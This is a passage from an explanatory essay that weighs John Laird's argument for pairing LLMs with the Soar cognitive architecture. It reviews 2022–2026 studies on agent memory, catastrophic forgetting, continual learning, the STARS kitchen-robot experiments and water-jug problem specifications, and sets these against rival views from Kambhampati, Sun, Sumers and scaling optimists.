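Current systems do badly at selection. *DyadMem* (2026) tested 20 LLMs on remembering their work with users. Given the right memories, the models answered 78.7% to 96.3% of questions correctly. When they had to build and search the memory themselves, the average fell to 57.4% for proprietary models and 47.7% for open-weight ones. The open-weight models recorded only 15.1% of what they should have. In a separate test of updating a memory, about four in five of the deletions models proposed were mistakes.

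Soar doesn't have to decide what to record, because it saves a snapshot at every decision. Engineers could give an LLM agent a complete log too, but the agent would then have to find the right entry among millions. Soar can search its snapshots, but it does so by matching symbols, and it has not had to handle the variety of ordinary conversation that *DyadMem* is concerned with.

A model may also fail to use a memory it has found. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that score nearly perfectly on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations, but fall to 40–60% on MemoryArena, where they have to use what they learned in one part of a task to complete a later part. Notes therefore meet Laird's requirement for a lasting record, but not yet reliably. They replace chunking less well, because a written procedure helps only if the system retrieves it and the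 model follows it, while a new Soar rule fires whenever its conditions match.

### Changing the weights

Catastrophic forgetting is still a serious problem when researchers write new knowledge into the network itself. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. After teaching the last fact, they asked the model new questions about the first 19.

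The model got 1% of these questions right when the training repeated the same statement of each fact, and 46% when it used 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and practical consequences. The training for the later facts made most of the difference. In a further experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others. The model retained the first fact far better when they taught the ten with varied examples, regardless of how they had taught the first. Even when the model failed every question about a fact after repetitive training, the statement of that fact typically still kept 69% of the boost in probability that training had given it.

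A score of 46% after 20 simple facts is far below what a working agent needs, although the model had only 4 billion parameters and a larger one might do better. Using notes worked much better. The original model got 91% right when the researchers put the fact in the prompt, though under more lenient grading.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating another small model, some by changing its prompt and others its weights. The researchers trained it on tool use, then on finance questions, then on biology. One method that rewrote the prompt improved the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only one method ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It changed the weights while using the previous version of the model as a teacher, which discouraged large departures from that version.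 But methods of this kind were slow to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning did that best, though it was sensitive to errors in the reward.

Some newer methods keep learned knowledge in a dedicated component. *RPMem* (2026) adds a memory made of trained parameters, which carries information about a user from one session to the next. With five different base models, it raised accuracy on a test of user preferences by about 6 to 20 percentage points compared with giving the model either the whole history or none of it, whichever worked better. Like the network that Laird's group wanted to add to Soar, this memory is trained and builds up as the agent is used. But remembering a user's preferences is a much smaller task than predicting an agent's next thought or action.

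Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic about forgetting. He calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm, according to the summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience. If he is right, Laird's objection applies to how developers train neural networks today, not to neural networks in general. The 2023 proposal already allowed for this possibility, since it depends on a network that can learn online.

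Even if researchers solve forgetting, developers may have reasons not to change the weights of a released model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is "loss of certification". Benchmark results, safety reviews and customers' own tests all apply to one exact set of weights, and any change puts them in doubt. A Soar agent would have the same problem if it had learned hundreds of rules since its last safety test. However, its engineers can read the new rules one by one, which no one can do with a change to millions of weights.

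## Combining language models with Soar, and the rival views

Laird's group has combined LLMs with Soar. The LLM supplies general knowledge, while Soar makes the decisions and stores what the agent learns. Two of the group's studies show how this works, though both used models that are now several generations old.

### A robot that checks the LLM's answers

In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024) had a simulated one-armed robot tidy a kitchen with 35 objects, put away 15 groceries, and clear 12 objects off an office desk. The robot's program builds on the group's earlier Soar agents, which learn tasks from a person's instructions. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) had already tried adding an LLM to one of those earlier agents.

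The robot needs a goal for each object. For a mug in the dish rack, the goal might be that the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed. The original agent asked a person for these goals, and the new one asks an LLM. Once it has a goal, the robot plans its own actions, and Soar turns a successful plan into lasting rules.

In the baseline version, the researchers put examples of suitable goals in the prompt, and the robot used the answer to which the LLM gave the highest average probability. Their new method, STARS, has three steps:

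1. Search: the robot collects a wide range of likely answers to each question.
2. Analysis and repair: the robot simulates using each answer. It checks that it can parse the sentence, that it can see every object mentioned, and that it can do what the goal requires. If a check fails, it tells the LLM why (for example, that it can't grab the dish rack) and asks again.
3. Selection: the robot lists the candidates and asks the LLM which is the most reasonable.

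GPT-3 produced and repaired the answers, and GPT-4 selected among them. The table shows the share of goals the robot achieved without anyone checking the LLM's answers, and how many words a person needed to bring that share to 100%.

| | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| Search only | 50.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Search and selection | 40.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
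| Search, analysis and repair | 77.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| All three steps | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| Words needed for 100%, baseline | 403 | 92 | 184 |
| Words needed for 100%, all three steps | 127 | 44 | 60 |

Having GPT-4 choose among the LLM's answers helped only after the robot had removed the ones it couldn't use, which were more than 70% of the answers in the kitchen and 85% in the office. GPT-4's selection from the remaining answers then added about 17 percentage points for the groceries and 29 for the office.

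Selection didn't help in the kitchen because nobody had told GPT-4 which dishes were dirty. Every goal the robot acted on there was reasonable, but some were wrong for this user. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table or counter were dirty, and gave it two similar facts, completion rose to 92.5%.

The word counts understate how much work the method saves. In the kitchen, the user needed 76 words to describe the chore and its parts. Excluding those, the user's feedback fell from 327 words to 51, mostly yes or no answers about goals the robot had already checked. When the user asked for the same chore again, two words were enough, and the robot completed it without consulting the LLM.

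This is good evidence that something has to check general knowledge against the particular robot and room, but much weaker evidence that Soar should do it. Any program with access to the robot's parser, its perception and some facts about its arm could run the checks. GPT-3 also could not see the room, and a current model that can look at camera images would probably suggest fewer impossible goals. An LLM agent could use a short file to record where 35 objects belong.

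The researchers ran most versions only once, although ten runs of the full method varied by only about two percentage points. They did not compare STARS directly with other LLM-controlled robots, because those learn sequences of actions rather than goals. With the checking, the kitchen chore used more than three times as many tokens as the baseline.

### Describing a problem so that Soar can search it

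The group's other study, *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024), tested whether an LLM could translate a problem into the form a program needs to search for a solution. Programmers usually do this translation.

The target is what Newell called a problem space, a set of possible states and a set of operators that turn one state into another. A problem adds initial states, goal states and constraints on the path between them. Soar can then look for a path by trying sequences of operators, without knowing anything else about the subject.

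The researchers used water-jug puzzles. In one, you have a 4-quart pail and a 9-quart pail and must bring exactly 6 quarts of water from the river. A state is the amount of water in each pail, and the operators are filling a pail, emptying it, and pouring one into the other. GPT-4 answered a fixed series of prompts about the initial state, the goal, the operators and so on. In response to some prompts, it reviewed and corrected its earlier answers. A researcher then translated the finished specification into Soar by hand.

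The researchers also asked GPT-4 to solve the puzzles directly, reasoning step by step. It did fairly well on familiar ones, so the altered versions are more informative:

- One puzzle mixed units, with a 4-quart pail, a 9-gallon pail and a target of 6 gallons. GPT-4 noticed that 4 quarts is one gallon, then treated the pail as holding 4 gallons anyway. The specification got the units right.
- Another had pails of 2, 3 and 5 gallons and a target of 4. GPT-4 gave the well-known solution for two pails from the film *Die Hard with a Vengeance*, which ignores the 2-gallon pail. Filling that pail twice and pouring it into the largest one is quicker. The specification included all three pails.
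- The last one replaced water with an invented form of energy on an alien spaceship. GPT-4 solved it directly, and the specification was also correct.

The LLM also suggested rules to narrow the search, such as not undoing the previous step. On one puzzle, such rules cut Soar's search from over 2 million decisions to about 15,000. But the LLM often advised against pouring water away, which most of the interesting puzzles require.

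Wray and colleagues call the results preliminary, and the tests cover a single family of puzzles, generally with one run per condition. Direct reasoning clearly failed on only one of the three altered puzzles, since the film's solution still works on the other two. Soar ran a standard search that a short program could do, and a current LLM could write that program. The study does show that a model can describe a problem correctly even when it makes mistakes solving it, and that a reliable search can use the description.

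Researchers are still working on this division of labor. According to *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), LLMs can write simple formal specifications in one attempt but struggle with complex planning and reasoning problems. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses LLMs to turn ordinary language into rules for Soar, a step that Wray and colleagues did by hand.

### What is missing, and whether training can supply it

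Scaling optimists doubt that this extra machinery will matter for long. They expect larger models, more reinforcement learning and simple supporting software to supply whatever LLMs still lack. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This formula, which has no separate term for memory or control, implies that intelligence keeps rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in resources.

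In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) imagine how a larger model might do the work of the missing parts itself. A future "GPT-N" could list its possible actions, simulate each one, and keep its entire long-term memory in a very long input. A still later model might do all this inside the network without writing anything down. Sumers and colleagues consider these extreme cases unlikely in the immediate future, but think it plausible that longer inputs will make separate memories less important.

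Neurosymbolic researchers think AI needs explicit symbols, rules or search as well as neural networks, but they differ on what the explicit part is for. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on deep learning alone, called for systems with explicit knowledge, reasoning and internal models of the world. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning, is more concerned with correctness. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues argued that LLMs can suggest plans but cannot guarantee the plans work.

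In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024), Ron Sun draws on the dual-process account from psychology, which holds that people have both implicit and explicit processes. Implicit processes, such as intuition, are automatic and depend on associations, while explicit ones are deliberate and often follow rules. Sun thinks LLMs capture intuition well but lack rigorous explicit thought. Like people, an LLM in one experiment Sun cites reasoned more accurately when the logically correct conclusion was also believable.

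Sun says that "maybe" training could supply that too. As a caution against ruling it out, Sun cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who predicted that computers would never beat the best chess players because they lacked human intuition. Deep Blue later did so largely by brute force. Sun still wants a separate symbolic system, partly so that people could inspect and control it, and partly to provide abilities such as metacognition and learning from a single example.

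On reasoning, events have favored the optimists. The growth in time horizons and the mathematical results came mostly from training, and Kambhampati's group found something similar in its own tests. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of a set of block-stacking problems, but only 52.8% when the researchers disguised the same problems with unrelated words. Training had not removed the weakness, but it had greatly expanded what the model could solve.

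Laird's objection about lasting learning is harder to resolve through training, because no training before a model's release can cover what happens afterward. Optimists can accept this and still hope that very long inputs will solve the problem, so the two sides disagree about whether such inputs will work over years of experience.

### Which part should be in charge

In Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo design, the LLM proposes a plan and a set of critics checks it. If a critic finds a fault, the system reports it to the LLM, which tries again. The system accepts a plan only when the critics pass it, so accepted plans are as reliable as the critics. The household robot works similarly when it rejects a goal and explains why. Wray, Kirk and Laird acknowledged the connection in the title of their 2025 journal version, which Soar's publications page lists as *Eliciting problem specifications for LLM-Modulo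 cognitive systems*.

Sun's proposed Clarion_L architecture shares control between LLMs and symbolic processes. One LLM handles intuition and another handles instinctive action, while symbolic processes work above them. The system can extract explicit rules from what the neural part has learned, and rules it uses often can become intuitive. Other subsystems handle motivation and regulate the rest. Sun bases the case for this design on experiments with earlier versions of Clarion, which used simpler networks, and reports no tests of Clarion_L itself.

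In Laird's designs, Soar uses its rules to make the final choice and can draw on an LLM or other network as one of several sources. Laird also wants more than a more reliable reasoner. In their 2023 symposium paper, he and his colleagues say they want "long-lived, adaptive, intelligent, embodied agents" that can perceive, act, communicate, plan and learn in several ways. An LLM with a perfect plan checker could satisfy Kambhampati but would fall short of Laird's aims if it couldn't remember its work from one day to the next. Sun's view is closer to Laird's because both want a whole mind, but Sun also wants the design to be psychologically realistic, while Laird mostly wants it to work.

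Sumers and colleagues would have the LLM do most of the reasoning. They point out that an LLM is harder to inspect than ordinary program code but copes better with situations the programmer did not anticipate. They therefore recommend using code sparingly, for general procedures such as search that make up for an LLM's weaknesses. This is a good argument against controlling a household robot with many handwritten rules. It is less persuasive where a wrong action would do serious damage, since an engineer may then prefer a robot that stops to one that improvises.

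### LLM agents and the word "alone"

The claim that an LLM alone is not enough has become harder to interpret, because many of today's most capable systems are LLMs with something added. Generative Agents is an early example. Park and colleagues created characters for a simulated world and gave each one a running list of its experiences. To decide what to do, a character retrieves memories according to how recent, important and relevant they are. The LLM also draws general conclusions from these memories, such as that the character now likes skiing, and saves them. It uses these conclusions to plan the character's day and revises the plan as things happen.

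Laird and colleagues credited this system with persistent learning. They also noted that its knowledge is "grounded" in its surroundings in an odd sense, because its characters interact with their world entirely through language.

Sumers and colleagues then drew on the tradition behind Soar to build a framework for LLM agents in general. They compare an LLM to a set of if-then rules, where the prompt is the condition and each possible continuation is an action with some probability. Their framework has the same four kinds of memory as Soar and a similar decision cycle. Generative Agents and Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, both fit the framework. Voyager writes short programs for skills such as making a sword, saves the ones that work, and combines them into more complicated skills.

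On one reading, all this vindicates Laird. Engineers who wanted agents to do sustained work ended up adding episodic memories, stores of skills and decision loops. Many weren't trying to copy Soar, which makes the resemblance better evidence that agents need these functions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) observes that agents' competence increasingly shows in how they carry out a whole task rather than in single model responses.

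*Holding a Steady Course* (2026) describes a fairly elaborate example, KEEL, an agent with lasting stores of skills and lessons. After each task, one component separates evidence of what worked from evidence of what failed, and others use it to propose skills and lessons. Each change must pass checks in ordinary program code before it enters the store. If a failure might have come from faulty infrastructure, the agent learns nothing from it. This fixed structure controls what the LLM agent learns, much as a cognitive architecture does.

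LLM agents can also be read as evidence against Laird's argument. Generative Agents added a list, a way of searching it and a few prompts to a language model, and none of these needed Soar's impasses, substates or chunking. A loop and a memory are so general that almost any successful agent would have them, so finding them in LLM agents is little evidence for Soar in particular. Laird and his co-authors had conceded in 2022 that AGI might come from a design quite unlike the human mind.

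Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the software around it give mixed evidence. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when its software preserved more of its earlier reasoning, which supports Laird's view. But on *Continual Learning Bench*, a purpose-built memory gave GPT-5.4 almost exactly the same gain as leaving the full history in its input. What an agent retains clearly matters, but there is much less evidence that it needs an elaborate architecture to retain it, at least for tasks this short.

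If Laird means only that an agent needs some way to retain experience after training ends, his claim is well supported. But few people would now dispute it, and it is no reason to choose Soar. The stronger claim, that a general agent needs a rich set of specialized memories and learning processes, would favor Soar, but work on LLM agents has not confirmed it.

### Soar's narrow range

Critics can also question whether Soar's builders are in a position to give advice on general intelligence, since Soar itself has never shown much breadth. Soar's publications page lists recent work on underwater navigation, factory assistance and changing lanes in traffic, but these are separate projects by different teams. A single LLM agent can attempt a far wider range of tasks without a programmer preparing it for each one.

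Researchers sympathetic to cognitive architectures make similar complaints. Sun writes that the architectures' capabilities "have been limited" and that the architectures often seem out of date. Sumers and colleagues think they lost popularity because they need many rules written in advance and work only where logical statements can describe the situation. Wray and colleagues admit that building broadly capable systems takes a great deal of labor, and that outsiders can doubt how much of an agent's ability is its own rather than its developers'.

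The best reply is that breadth comes mainly from knowledge, and Laird's group wants LLMs to provide that knowledge. Soar's narrowness may show only that people can't write down enough knowledge by hand. In the robot study, an LLM suggested suitable goals for 58 different objects without anyone having to write a rule for each. Laird's criticism that LLMs lack a memory could also be right even if Soar itself never led to general intelligence.

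The reply defends Laird's diagnosis better than his remedy. Programmers still had to give the robot a parser and tell it which kinds of object it could grab, and it did only three chores. If the LLM supplies nearly all the breadth, Laird has to show that Soar adds more than a simple loop and a file of notes would. A fair test would put the same current LLM into both kinds of system, run them in the same household for several months, and count the completed chores, the corrections from people and the repeated mistakes. Laird's group compared its systems with simpler ways of prompting an LLM, but not with an LLM agent with its own memory.
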